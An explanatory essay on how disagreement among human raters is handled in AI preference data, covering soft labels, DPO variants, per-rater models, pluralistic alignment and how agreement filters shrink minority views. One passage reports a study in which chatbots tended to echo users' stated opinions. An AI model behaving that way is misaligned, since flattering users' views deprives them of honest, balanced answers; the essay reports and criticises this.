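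Five labels per item with a 30% minority and 15 with a 10% minority both give an average of 1.5 minority labels per item. Since NUTMEG learns about a group only from that group's own labels, this average probably matters more than the total. With random assignment, about a fifth of items would have no label from the 10% group even at 15 labels each. Ivey and colleagues recommend ensuring that each group labels enough items, instead of just collecting more labels from everyone. A developer who assigned two members of the small group to every item would need far fewer labels in total.

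On real data, NUTMEG's results were mixed. Ivey and colleagues used ratings of how polite or offensive texts were, and grouped the raters by gender, age, race or education. They trained classifiers on labels from NUTMEG and from other methods, then compared the predictions with the labels of people who had not contributed to the training data. For politeness, NUTMEG's labels produced better predictions than labels from majority voting or MACE, or the unmerged labels. For offensiveness, the methods did not differ significantly. Ivey and colleagues think people disagreed about offensiveness for reasons unrelated to those groups. For example, some may object to any swearing, even in an encouraging message.

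### Who defines the groups

NUTMEG protects a minority only if the developer treats it as a separate group. Suppose the ten raters are five men and five women, with one dissenter of each sex, and the developer groups them by gender. Each dissenter is outnumbered four to one within their group and still matches its majority on 70% of items. NUTMEG would give both dissenters a score of about 0.4, as MACE did.

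The same thing happens to anyone who disagrees with their own group. About 30% of Black raters in DICES-350 did not call the lynching conversation unsafe, and a model with one correct answer for Black raters would treat those labels as spam. Ivey and colleagues acknowledge that real groups vary internally and call the single answer per group a simplification. In their real-data test, they also left out any group that supplied 5% or less of the labels, to make sure each group had enough data, so the smallest minorities got no answer of their own.

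Smaller groups would contain fewer dissenters, but each would have fewer labels. In the extreme case, each rater is a group of one, every label is correct by definition, and the model cannot detect carelessness by comparing raters.

A developer could instead group raters by how they answer, which Ivey and colleagues suggested but did not test. This would put the two dissenters together whatever their age or gender, but it could also group colluding spam raters. If one person runs two accounts and enters the same random answers in both, the accounts agree on every item, and NUTMEG would classify them as a fully competent minority. Raters who always click "yes" are less of a problem when they form their own group, because a habit fits their answers better in the model than a series of opinions does.

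Clear gold questions can separate the colluders from the dissenters. The two dissenters agree with everybody else about the 70 clear items, whereas two accounts submitting the same random answers would get about half of them wrong. Two raters who both paste the task into the same chatbot are harder to tell from dissenters. They would probably pass the gold questions, give sensible reasons and answer repeated items consistently, and their shared answers would look like the considered view of a small group.

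## Training on soft labels and on individual raters' judgments

Suppose a developer has removed the careless raters and kept the dissenting ones, and eight of ten raters prefer response A while two prefer response B. The simplest way to train a model on this split is to use a soft label, which records the share of raters who chose each response (0.8 for A and 0.2 for B) instead of recording only the majority's choice.

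Soft labels avoid the main fault of majority voting, which is that it discards minority judgments, but they record only how large the minority was. Methods that train on individual raters' judgments also record who dissented, though they need many more labels from each rater.

### The soft-label loss

Training adjusts a model to reduce a loss, a number that is low when the model's predictions fit the labels. The usual loss here is cross-entropy. If $p$ is the share of raters who chose A, and $q$ is the model's predicted probability that a rater chooses A, then

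$$L = -p \ln q - (1-p)\ln(1-q)$$

In a reward model, the Bradley-Terry formula calculates $q$ from only the gap between the two scores. The slope of the loss with respect to that gap is $q - p$. With $p = 0.8$, training widens the gap when $q$ is below 0.8 and narrows it when $q$ is above 0.8, so the gap settles at 1.39. A majority vote changes $p$ from 0.8 to 1. The slope is then $q - 1$, which is always negative, so training keeps widening the gap until the developer stops training or a penalty on large scores prevents further widening.

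*The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), a guide to the technique behind many image generators, describes the same loss. It equals the KL divergence between the raters' split and the model's prediction, plus the entropy of the split. The entropy is constant, so minimising the loss is the same as minimising the KL divergence. For an 80/20 split the entropy is 0.50, so even a perfect model has a loss of 0.50 on this item, while a model trained on the majority label can get close to 0. A developer who compared the two losses directly would wrongly prefer the majority label.

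A developer can get the same result without soft labels by training on every rater's label. Reward-model training normally uses pairs of one chosen and one rejected response, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. The developer can list the comparison ten times, with A as the chosen response in eight copies and B in two. The average slope is

$$0.8\,(q - 1) + 0.2\,(q - 0) = q - 0.8$$

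which is the slope for the soft label. If the ten copies fall into different training steps, individual steps will vary, but the expected slope is the same.

This holds only if every item has equal weight. In HelpSteer2, two more raters labeled an item when the first three disagreed widely. If NVIDIA had trained on every label it collected, each of those items would have counted five-thirds as much as an ordinary one. Dividing each label's weight by the number of labels on its item removes the difference.

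Both methods also keep careless labels. If 15% of raters click at random, a 20% minority appears to be 24.5%. A developer who knows the rate of random clicking can calculate the true share, (0.245 − 0.075) / 0.85 = 0.2, but developers rarely know that rate. Removing some noise before training can therefore help. For example, NUTMEG's labels predicted politeness ratings better than the unmerged labels did.

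### Soft labels in direct preference optimisation

Instead of scoring responses with a separate reward model, DPO measures how far training has shifted the language model's odds between two responses, and treats that shift as the reward gap:

$$h = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(A)\,/\,\pi(B)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)\,/\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}$$

To use soft labels in DPO, the developer replaces the score gap in the cross-entropy loss with $h$. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) calls this conservative DPO. It trains the predicted probability towards the soft label, whereas ordinary DPO trains it towards 1.

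For an 80/20 split, conservative DPO settles at $h$ = 1.39, so a small β can still make the minority's answer very rare, as it does with a separate reward model.

The paper argues against conservative DPO and proposes geometric DPO instead, which multiplies $h$ by $2p - 1$ inside the loss. This factor is 0.9 for a 95/5 split, 0.6 for 80/20 and 0 for 50/50, so evenly divided pairs have no effect on training. The paper justifies this by taking a 50/50 label to mean that the two responses are equally good. It reports consistently better results than existing methods on standard tests.

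Geometric DPO is a poor choice for preserving minority views, because the factor reduces the influence of divided pairs but leaves their target at 1. Suppose panels of three raters judge many similar pairs on which the population splits 80/20. Unanimous panels favour A 64 times as often as B, which fits a gap of ln 64. Panels that split two to one favour A four times as often, which would fit a gap of ln 4. But the loss divides the gap by three for these pairs, so the full gap that fits them best is 3 × ln 4, which also equals ln 64.

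The resulting gap is 4.16, the same as if the developer had dropped every pair on which the panel split. With five raters per pair, the gap would be 6.93. Adding raters makes each soft label more accurate, but under this method it also makes the minority's answer rarer. The paper recommends a larger β with geometric DPO, which would partly offset this effect.

The paper's experiments don't test this problem, because its soft labels came from a language model, PaLM 2-L, rather than groups of people. A label of 0.7 is that model's confidence that one response is better, and a label of 0.5 may well mean that neither is. The paper also assumes that users want the single most probable answer, so it faults conservative DPO for reproducing the whole distribution of the training data in a small simulation, including a peak at low-reward answers. This criticism is fair if the developer wants one best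 answer, but it carries less weight if the developer wants a range.

### What a share of raters leaves out

A panel of three raters can't split 80/20. The table shows how often a panel drawn from a population split 80/20 unanimously picks the majority's choice, and the standard error of the panel's soft label (roughly, how far the label typically falls from 0.8).

| Raters per item | Appears unanimous for the majority | Standard error |
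|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51% | 23 points |
| 5 | 33% | 18 points |
| 10 | 11% | 13 points |
| 20 | 1% | 9 points |
| 100 | practically never | 4 points |

These errors cancel out over many items because the average soft label is still 0.8. A reward model trained on thousands of similar pairs can learn the right split even with only three raters per pair. With majority voting, the error remains because the average label is 0.896 however many pairs the developer collects.

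The errors matter more when a question resembles nothing else in the data. If opinion on such a question is split 80/20 and three raters judge it, there is a 52% chance that its label will show no disagreement (51% that all three choose the majority's answer and 1% that all three choose the minority's). Small panels are also a poor way to find contested items, because about half of the items with an 80/20 split will look settled.

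A 50/50 label could mean that raters hold firm and opposite views, or that none of them cares and each picked at random. A larger panel doesn't help to tell these apart. Geometric DPO treats an even split as indifference, which would be a serious mistake on a question about religion.

Labels that record the strength of each preference can partly separate the two cases. In an example from *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025), four raters judged whether "Have you seen an alien craft?" and "Have you ever seen an alien?" mean the same thing. On a scale from −5 to 5, they gave scores of −3, −1, 4 and 5. Reduced to yes or no, these scores are an even split, just as −1, −1, 1 and 1 would be. The full scale shows that two raters were confident the questions matched and that another clearly disagreed.

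Soft labels also discard the raters' identities. In the ten-rater example, the same two people dissent on all 30 contested items. If a different pair had dissented on each item, none of the 100 soft labels would change, although the raters would then have no consistent minority view.

Training on soft labels instead of individual raters' judgments affects how a model answers related questions. Suppose two of ten raters give the minority answer to both of two contested questions, and the other eight give the majority answer to both. A model that matches the soft labels perfectly but answers each question independently gives both minority answers only 4% of the time, although 20% of the raters do. It gives one minority and one majority answer 32% of the time, a combination that none of the raters chose.

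### Models that predict individual raters

*Dealing with Disagreements* (Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2022) avoids this by giving a model one output per rater. The outputs share the part of the network that processes the text, but each is trained only on its own rater's labels. If a rater never saw an item, their output predicts how they would have labeled it. The developer can merge the predictions into a soft label, take a majority vote, or keep them separate. In the ten-rater example, two of the ten outputs would learn the dissenting view and apply it consistently to related questions.

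Each output needs enough labels to learn from, so this approach suits a small group of long-term raters better than a large crowd. HelpSteer3-Preference has about 40,000 samples and more than 6,400 raters. With three ratings per sample, the average rater would have supplied about 19 ratings, too few to show much about a person's views on a new subject.

In *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Lam and colleagues, 2022), the developer decides how many members of a jury should come from each group. The system fills the seats with raters from the dataset, predicts how each would label the item, and combines the predictions into a verdict.

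The jury's composition can change the outcome. Suppose jurors rated the lynching conversation in DICES-350 "unsafe" at their groups' rates, 70% for Black raters and 36% for White raters. A jury of two Black and ten White members would then cast an average of 5.0 of its 12 votes for "unsafe", while a jury with six of each would cast an average of 6.4, a majority. Jury learning requires the developer to choose the mix explicitly, but it doesn't provide a rule for choosing it well.

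In *When the Majority Is Wrong*, Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) suggest such a rule for offensive language. Their system predicts which group a text targets and how members of that group would rate it. The lynching conversation would get the predicted ratings of Black raters, most of whom found it unsafe, even if they were a small minority of the panel. This gives more influence to the people a text could hurt, which is sensible when judging whether the text is offensive. The rule doesn't apply to the necklace question, which targets nobody. Like NUTMEG's single answer per group, it could also hide disagreement within the group.

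### Reward models that output a distribution

Some reward models, like those of Siththaranjan and colleagues, represent disagreement without identifying raters. They give each response a probability distribution over scores, and the predicted preference is the chance that one response's score exceeds the other's. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) shows that the Bradley-Terry model is a special case of this approach. The Bradley-Terry model assumes the same amount of randomness for every pair. If the developer lets the randomness vary, a divisive response can have a wider distribution than a bland one.

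Comparisons with a third response can show whether an even split means that two responses are equally good or that raters disagree. Suppose that half of all raters value response A at 5 and the other half at −5. Everybody values B at 0 and C at 2, and each rater chooses according to the Bradley-Terry formula. Raters split 50/50 between A and B, which would normally suggest that the two are equally good. But A beats C 48% of the time, while B beats C only 12% of the time. No single score for A fits both its 50% against B and its 48% against C, but a wide distribution of scores does.

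Siththaranjan and colleagues don't establish when their method estimates these distributions accurately. Even an accurate distribution doesn't show who gave the high scores, so the distributions for two divisive responses don't show whether the same people like both.

### How well current systems predict disagreement

Learning With Disagreements (LeWiDi) is a competition for systems that predict how people's labels differ. Fifteen teams submitted predictions to its third edition, in 2025. One task was to predict the soft label for each item, and the other was to predict the label that a particular rater had given.

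The four datasets cover irony in online posts, sarcasm, paraphrases and natural language inference. The table gives the errors in predicting individual raters' judgments. For irony and inference, the figures are error rates. For sarcasm and paraphrases, they are the average distance between the predicted score and the rater's, as a share of the scale.

| Dataset | Best system | Always the most common label | Random guessing |
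|---|---|---|---|
| Irony | 28.9% | 31.6% | 49.9% |
| Sarcasm | 15.6% | 23.9% | 35.2% |
| Paraphrases | 8.0% | 36.2% | 36.7% |
| Inference | 12.4% | 34.5% | 49.7% |

The results were least encouraging on the irony dataset, where the best system correctly predicted 71% of individual labels, compared with 68% for a program that ignored both the rater and the text. No other team did significantly better than that program. Leonardelli and colleagues suspect that this dataset was harder because it had so many raters (506).

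The paraphrase and inference results look much better, but these tasks were easier. The same four people labelled every item, so systems had hundreds of examples of each person's judgment. The raters also explained each label, and the leading systems used these explanations. A reader can often work out the label from the explanation, so the scores may overstate how well a system could predict raters who gave only labels.

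The inference labels come from the first round of VariErr, before raters had reviewed their own explanations. The raters themselves later judged about 15% of the different labels in that round to be errors, so a system could gain credit for predicting raters' mistakes as well as their views.

An average error rate can also hide a failure to predict dissenters' judgments. In the ten-rater example, a program that always predicted the majority's answer would be wrong about only 60 of the 1,000 labels, or 6%, but those 60 would be every label on which the two dissenters disagreed with the majority. Reporting results separately for raters who often disagree with the majority would show how well a system represents them.

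For soft labels, the best system's predicted share of "ironic" labels was off by an average of about 21 percentage points, compared with 26 for a program that always predicted the same distribution. Some of this error is unavoidable because most items had only a handful of raters. With five raters, even a perfect prediction would differ from the observed share by an average of 13 points if the true split were 80/20, and 19 points if it were 50/50. The top system may therefore be closer to the best possible score than it appears, but checking this would require more raters per item.

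The winning team, Sorensen and Choi (2025, *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025*), gave a language model as many of a rater's earlier labels as would fit in its prompt. These labels greatly improved predictions, while age, gender and other demographic details made almost no difference. Another team, which used a smaller model, did get better predictions by including raters' nationality and ethnicity, so the result may depend on the type of model. But for a developer choosing what to collect, more labels from each rater look more useful than more personal details.

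Predicting each rater's judgments separately didn't seem to make the soft labels worse. The three highest-ranked teams on the soft-label task all did this and then merged the predictions. Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025), who came second, found in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* that this approach was competitive using ten examples per rater.

Every rater in the test data had also appeared in the training data, so the competition didn't measure how well systems predict the judgments of people outside the training data. Almost none of a chatbot's users are among the developer's raters. The four datasets also contain no preference labels, and people's choices between chatbot answers may be easier or harder to predict than the labels they do contain.

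### Keeping every rating and the effect on toxicity

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether handling raters' disagreement differently changes the finished model. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to judge chatbot responses to prompts about gender. Each person rated five responses on five qualities, including toxicity and helpfulness, giving 27,375 ratings. The toxicity experiment used 5,475 of these, an average of 3.1 for each of 1,761 responses.

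They prepared the toxicity ratings in five ways and used DPO to train seven language models on each version. The models had between 1 and 14 billion parameters, and all had their safety restrictions removed. GPT-4o-mini then scored the toxicity of the trained models' answers from 0 to 1. The table gives the average change from the models' scores before DPO. The label counts follow from the study's description of each method, assuming every remaining rating was used once.

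| Treatment of the ratings | Labels available | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 5,475 | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings and round | 1,761 | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | 1,761 | −0.158 |
| Use one rater per response | 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous responses | about 260 | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 53% more than majority voting did. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement is a useful signal and that majority voting suppresses minority perspectives. The result should reassure developers who worry that keeping dissent will make a model less safe, but it doesn't support the conclusion about minority perspectives.

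Keeping every rating gave the models about three times as many labels as taking a majority vote, and about 21 times as many as requiring unanimity. More labels usually improve training whatever they contain. The researchers equalised the amount of data when they compared demographic groups, but not in this experiment.

The one-rater version comes close to a fair comparison with majority voting because it also has one label per response, but it keeps dissenting ratings in proportion to how common they are. It did slightly worse than majority voting, when it should have done better if preserving dissent were what reduced toxicity.

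Averaging provides further evidence against the study's conclusion. It also leaves one label per response, with no record of whether anyone disagreed, yet it did almost as well as keeping every rating. A likelier explanation is that both methods make the labels less noisy by using the information in all three or so ratings. Majority voting uses much less of it. Three raters choosing from five ratings will often pick three different ones, and the researchers broke such ties at random. Majority voting is then the same as choosing one rater, which may be why majority voting and choosing one rater scored so similarly.

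A less toxic model also does not necessarily represent minorities better. Suppose a fifth of raters like blunt answers that the rest consider rude. A model that never gave a blunt answer would get an excellent toxicity score but would not represent those raters. The scores also come from a single judge, GPT-4o-mini, and may match some groups' standards of toxicity better than others'. Two human experts agreed with its scores about 85% of the time on a sample of 50 responses, which is reassuring about accuracy but is little evidence that people with other standards would agree.

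Men in the study rated the same responses as less toxic than women did, and models trained on men's ratings produced answers that scored 0.035 higher for toxicity than those from models trained on women's ratings. A developer who judged the data by toxicity alone would drop the men's ratings and lose one of the views the study was meant to preserve.

Even the version with every rating had already been through quality control. Ali and colleagues removed about a quarter of the people they recruited, for failing attention checks, finishing in under five minutes or choosing the same rating for all five qualities. The last rule excludes people who probably aren't reading, such as someone who strongly agrees that a response is both toxic and helpful, but it also excludes anyone who answers "neutral" five times, who may just have no opinion.

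## Agreement targets against pluralistic and distributional goals

Soft labels and models of individual raters can reproduce only the disagreement that quality control has left in the data. How much disagreement a developer needs depends on the model's purpose. A model meant to serve people with different values needs labels that show how those people differ, but an agreement target, such as a minimum kappa, requires labels on which raters seldom differ.

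### Three kinds of pluralism

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes three things that a pluralistic model might do. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a survey, illustrates them with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. In its invented figures, 50% of people want a broad expansion, 30% want an expansion with exemptions, and 20% want no change.

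- An Overton pluralistic model sets out every reasonable view, so its answer would present all three. The name comes from the "Overton window", political scientists' term for the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable.
- A steerable model faithfully follows a perspective that someone specifies. If a user told it to put access for people with limited mobility first, it would argue consistently from that priority.
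- A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer about as often as a stated population does, so a fifth of its answers would favour no change.

The Overton aim requires data that contain each reasonable view and some evidence that enough people hold it. Sorensen and colleagues suggest surveying people, grouping similar answers, and then polling on which answers are reasonable, with a minimum level of support for an answer to count. The exact share of people holding each view matters little, so the data can remain usable after losing some dissenting raters. Dropping contested items does far more harm because it removes entire questions, and majority voting leaves only one view per question.

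Filtering out dissenting raters can also make a contested question look settled. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as correct, rather than merely reasonable, if the overwhelming majority of people from various backgrounds would agree with it. A developer who measured agreement after removing dissenters could conclude that a question had one correct answer when it had two reasonable ones.

Wu and Bodhwani propose two measures for Overton answers. Coverage is the share of people's views that the answer includes, and validity is the share of the answer's views that people hold. Suppose people hold four views on a question, but filtering has removed one of them from the reference list. Measured against that list, an answer that gives all four views has a validity of 75%, while an answer that gives only the remaining three scores 100% on both measures.

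Steering requires labels that the developer can link to a person, a group or a value. Merging labels across groups destroys this link. An agreement filter that compares each rater with all the others keeps the link but changes what each group appears to think. In DICES-350, 70% of Black raters called the lynching conversation unsafe. If a filter removed half of those raters and 5% of the Black raters who disagreed with them, the figure would fall to 55%. A developer steering a model towards the views of Black Americans would then have the wrong target.

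The distributional goal is the hardest to meet because the data must preserve each view's share in a population the developer has specified. Any practice that removes one view more often than another changes those shares.

One model may not be able to meet all three aims. On the car-free streets question, an Overton model gives every user the same three views, while a distributional model may give each user only one. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports the argument that standard training is compatible with the Overton aim, since long chatbot answers usually mention a few perspectives. Sorensen and colleagues are less confident, because raters tend to prefer assertive answers. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains one small model directly to cover several views.

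### How a filter changes a minority's share

Suppose that 20% of raters hold a minority view, and that a filter removes half of them and 5% of everyone else. The minority's share of the remaining raters is

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.5}{0.2 \times 0.5 + 0.8 \times 0.95} = \frac{0.10}{0.86} = 11.6\%$$

The filter has removed 14% of raters, slightly less than the 15% that the DICES-350 team marked as low quality, so the total would not look alarming. The 50% and 5% removal rates are assumptions, because nobody seems to have published the real rates for preference data. The table shows how the result changes with the share of the minority that the filter removes, with the majority's removal rate held at 5%.

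| Minority raters removed | All raters removed | Minority's share afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 20% |
| 25% | 9% | 16.5% |
| 50% | 14% | 11.6% |
| 75% | 19% | 6.2% |
| 90% | 22% | 2.6% |

How much a filter distorts the shares depends on the ratio between the two groups' chances of staying, not on its strictness alone. If it removed half of both groups, the minority would still have 20%. Here the ratio is 0.5 / 0.95 = 0.53, and the filter multiplies the minority's odds by that amount. Each further filter multiplies the odds again, so a second one with the same rates would reduce the minority to 6.5%.

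A model that matches the filtered data perfectly gives the minority's answer 11.6% of the time, 8.4 percentage points below the true 20%. If the developer has filtered the test data in the same way, this model's measured error is zero, while a model that had learned the true rate would show an error of 8.4 points. The developer would therefore choose the distorted model over the accurate one. Collecting more labels wouldn't help if they all went through the same filter.

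The developer therefore needs a test set that has not been filtered for agreement. It will contain some careless answers, and random clicking distorts the shares in the opposite direction from filtering, by making a minority look larger than it is. Using both the filtered and unfiltered test sets would at least show how much the result depends on the filter.

### Matching the total while misrepresenting each group

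Even an unfiltered test can miss serious errors if it compares only overall shares. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two groups of equal size, one in which 80% of people prefer option A and one in which 20% do. A model reverses the groups, predicting 20% for the first and 80% for the second. Its overall error is zero because the actual and predicted shares across both groups are 50%, but its prediction for each group is wrong by 60 percentage points.

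They present this as a mathematical possibility, not an observation. A milder version could easily arise from quality control. Suppose the developer compares raters only with others in their own group, perhaps to protect the smaller group, and the filter removes half of each group's dissenters and 5% of its majority. Support for A becomes 88.4% in one group and 11.6% in the other. The average is still exactly 50%, but each group now looks more united than it is. A model trained on these labels and steered towards either group would exaggerate that group's majority view.

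A model's overall error can also be small even when it has lost a view completely. In another of Wu and Bodhwani's examples, people split 70/20/10 over three answers while the model predicts 70/30/0. Only 10 points of probability are misplaced, yet the model never gives the answer that one person in ten chooses. Wu and Bodhwani recommend checking separately that the model still gives each credible answer some probability.

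*From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka, 2026) raises a different objection to relying on overall shares. Suppose 80% of users tell a chatbot they hold one view, 20% tell it they hold the opposite view, and it agrees with all of them. Its answers then match the population exactly, but no user sees the opposing view. In a small test on contested questions, two older models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, tended to follow the user's stated view, and both scored poorly on a measure of whether they changed position for good reasons. A developer can check for this tendency by asking a model the same question with and without a stated opinion.

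### Training a model to match survey answers

Standard alignment training seems to move models away from people's range of opinions. Sorensen and colleagues compared several models before and after this training, using multiple-choice questions from international opinion surveys. They measured the gap between the models' answers and people's answers with the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. The distance from US answers rose from 0.37 to 0.53 for Llama 2 13B and from 0.36 to 0.52 for Gemma 7B. These models are now old, and the comparison covers all of their alignment training, so it doesn't show how much of the change came from cleaning labels.

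Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, tested whether training can move a model in the other direction. Jo used 1,506 multiple-choice questions from a Pew Research Center survey panel, along with the share of respondents who chose each option. For example, 53.8% said increasing federal spending on education should be a top priority, and 3.9% said it should not be done at all. Jo trained a small model, Llama-3.2 1B, on 70% of the questions, using these shares as soft labels, and kept 15% for a final test.

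The measure was the Wasserstein distance, which reflects how much probability is misplaced and how far it would have to move along the scale. It averaged 0.22 before training and 0.13 on the unseen questions afterwards. This is a clear improvement, but Jo achieved roughly half of it just by adjusting the model's temperature, a setting that makes its probabilities more or less even without changing their order. The best single temperature reduced the distance to 0.17, so much of the original problem was probably overconfidence rather than ignorance of public opinion.

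Jo also trained the model on one topic at a time and tested it on others. The model improved in nearly every combination, and some of the largest gains came from training on politics or COVID-19 and testing on trust in institutions. This is encouraging for developers who can't survey people on every topic. But Jo compared these results only with the untrained model, so some of the gains may again come from less confident predictions. If opinions do transfer between topics, a filter's distortions should transfer too, and a developer could not contain them by filtering only a few topics.

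Open-ended questions were much harder. Jo used answers from the game show *Family Feud*, where, for example, 49 out of 100 people named magazines as something to read besides books. On unseen questions, training reduced the error from 0.74 to 0.67, where 1 means no overlap with people's answers. The trained model also became worse at other tasks. It cut off about a third of its short stories and told jokes without their punchlines, probably because the training answers were short. After training on the Pew questions, the model instead did worse on a general knowledge test.

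These results come from one very small model in a workshop paper, so larger models may behave differently. The model was also trained on answers to survey questions, not choices between chatbot responses. Still, the results suggest that matching known shares on multiple-choice questions is feasible, which makes the accuracy of those shares more important.

### PRISM and Community Alignment

Two public datasets come closer to what pluralistic training needs. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes both and introduces one of them, Community Alignment.

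| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Comparisons not in English | 1% | 66% |
| Typical comparisons per rater (median) | 19 | 67 |
| Raters per prompt | 1 | At least 10 on 2,582 prompts |

PRISM keeps each rater's labels separate and links them to a profile of the rater, so it can support steering. Each prompt has only one rater, so nobody could have filtered the data by comparing raters' answers to the same prompt. This also means PRISM doesn't show how opinion divides on any particular prompt. A developer can only estimate that by treating similar prompts as if they were the same.

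Community Alignment covers the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Its instructions told raters to rely only on their own preferences and not to consider what the company might value, so the task was descriptive. The prompts with at least ten raters can show that opinion is divided, but ten raters give only a rough estimate of the split.

The team removed more than 350 raters, roughly one in ten, without using agreement on contested items. In the training phase, about 9% of tasks were attention tests in which only one response was related to the prompt. For example, a prompt requesting an essay for a school science project might be followed by one essay, a recipe, a joke and a message about booking a cruise. The team removed raters who failed two of these tests. Auditors also graded the reasons raters wrote for their choices, and the team removed people who repeatedly gave poor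 reasons, copied text or seemed to be using AI tools.

These checks are much fairer to dissenters than an agreement filter, since a person with unusual values can still recognise a recipe. But they may not treat all raters equally, because raters in all five countries had to write their reasons in English so that the auditors could read them. A careful rater from Brazil or Italy with limited English might give short, vague reasons that look like a lack of effort. Zhang, Milli and colleagues acknowledge that the language requirement may have made it harder to recruit less educated people, but they don't say which groups lost the most raters.

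The total number of removals alone sets some limits on the possible distortion. Suppose 20% of the 3,603 raters, a count that excludes the 350 who left, hold a particular view. Its share among everyone recruited would then be 18% if none of the 350 held it and 27% if all of them did. The real distortion is probably much smaller than this range allows, since many of those who left may not have been reading at all.

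### Options that raters never saw

Even if every rater is kept, the data contains only their choices among the responses they saw. Zhang, Milli and colleagues give the example of a user who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would like an answer that draws on their faith, while others would prefer a secular one. If all the responses are secular, a rater who would prefer a religious answer still has to pick one of them, and the label doesn't show that preference.

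Researchers scored responses from 21 language models on two dimensions from research on world values. One runs from traditional to secular-rational values, and the other from survival values, such as economic security, to self-expression. They generated sets of four responses to everyday prompts by sampling each response separately, which is the usual method. On average, only 15% of the sets contained a traditional response, and 30% contained one that expressed survival values.

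Leaving out the responses a minority prefers can hide more of its preferences than removing raters does. Suppose 20% of raters would choose a traditional response whenever they saw one. If only 15% of prompts offer one, 3% of all labels (0.2 × 0.15) record that choice, even with no raters removed. The filter that cuts the minority from 20% to 11.6% would then reduce the figure from 3% to 1.7%.

An experiment with PRISM's prompts supports this argument. Zhang, Milli and colleagues replaced the human raters with a GPT-4o judge that always chose the response closest to a given value. They then trained models on the judge's choices and measured how often the new models beat the originals on that value. Because there were no dissenting raters to filter out, any failure had to come mainly from the responses. When Llama-3.1-8B was trained with DPO to favor traditional values, using PRISM's original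 responses, it beat the model it started from 56% of the time, not far above the 50% expected by chance.

They then asked a single model to write four responses at once that "represent diverse values". They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of response makes another of the same kind less likely. The win rate rose to 81%, and the share of everyday prompts with at least one traditional response rose from 15% to 60%. The claim that standard methods "cannot" learn these values from PRISM is a little too strong, since one method reached a win rate of 65% for survival values. Still, getting more varied responses from one model clearly helped much more than taking responses from 21 different models.

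Community Alignment uses this method for its own responses. With this method, the model still determines which values count as diverse, and the tests cover only two dimensions. Letting raters reject all the responses and describe what they wanted would reveal some of the remaining gaps. The researchers did this in a preliminary study with about 200 people per country.

Their best-known result is that the models' responses match only 41% of human preferences. It comes from a survey of 15,000 people, who each saw up to 20 prompts and chose among four responses to each prompt. Three responses represented the two ends and the middle of one of two value dimensions, and the fourth was Llama's ordinary answer. The researchers averaged each person's choices into a score on each dimension, then counted the people who scored at least as high as the lowest-scoring model on both. People outside this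 41% leaned further towards traditional or survival values than any of the models.

The 41% probably exaggerates the mismatch. The main analysis leaves out every case in which a participant chose Llama's ordinary answer, which Americans did 61% of the time, so it excludes the cases in which people were happiest with what a current model would say. The exclusion also means that an American's score on each dimension rests on only about three choices, while a model's rests on about 21. Even if people and models all chose at random, the people's scores would vary more than two and a half times as much as the models'. The lack of traditional responses is better evidence of uniformity because it doesn't depend on these scores.

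### Why developers still want agreement targets

Agreement targets save money. When there is one right answer, two or three raters who agree are usually enough, whereas estimating an 80/20 split to within about four points takes 100 raters. Community Alignment's raters earned $28 to $90 an hour. If a comparison takes three minutes, one label costs $1.40 to $4.50, and 100 labels for a single item cost $140 to $450. Most developers would rather spend that money on 100 different prompts.

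Agreement targets also make it easier to hold a supplier to account. A developer who buys labels from another company may never meet the raters, but both sides can calculate agreement without knowing the right answers. However, an agreement target gives the supplier a reason to remove dissenters or hire people who think alike. Community Alignment suggests a better contract, with targets that a supplier can't meet just by removing people with unusual opinions. It grouped raters into batches of about 500 and didn't let a batch start the main work until it had passed 85% of its attention tests. It also required that auditors rate at least 85% of the written reasons as medium or high quality.

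Safety rules are a stronger reason for wanting agreement. A rule against helping people make weapons is of little use if a model breaks it in proportion to the number of people who dislike it. A model that gave a dangerous answer 1% of the time would do so 10,000 times in a million requests. Sorensen and colleagues warn that distributional pluralism is unsuitable where a developer needs tight control over a model. They also allow safety restrictions to limit which answers count as reasonable. Raters who apply such a rule should agree, though a varied group of people could still help decide what it should be.

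Agreement targets are equally justified for factual tasks. If one rater in five believes something false, a model shouldn't repeat it to a fifth of its users. None of these reasons applies to the necklace question, where a low kappa may accurately reflect differences in people's tastes.

### Possible compromises

The most obvious compromise is to set agreement targets by task type. A developer could require high agreement on whether a response is accurate or breaks a rule, and set no agreement target for which response people prefer. For preferences, the supplier would instead have to meet targets for attention tests and self-consistency. Somebody would have to classify the tasks, and misclassifying one can remove a real disagreement or preserve a factual error. Splitting each judgment into separate questions, as Coyne recommends, would leave fewer tasks that are hard to classify, but raters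 would take longer over each pair.

Developers could also report how many raters they removed from each group. Suppose group X makes up 30% of the raters and group Y makes up 70%. Half of X and about 7% of Y hold the minority view, which comes to 20% overall. The filter from the earlier calculation would remove 27.5% of X but only 8.2% of Y, and a report by group would show the disparity. But if 20% of each group held the view, the filter would remove 14% of both. The report would then show no disparity, even though the share of raters holding the minority view had fallen from 20% to 11.6%. Developers should therefore also compare how the removed and remaining raters answered the contested items.

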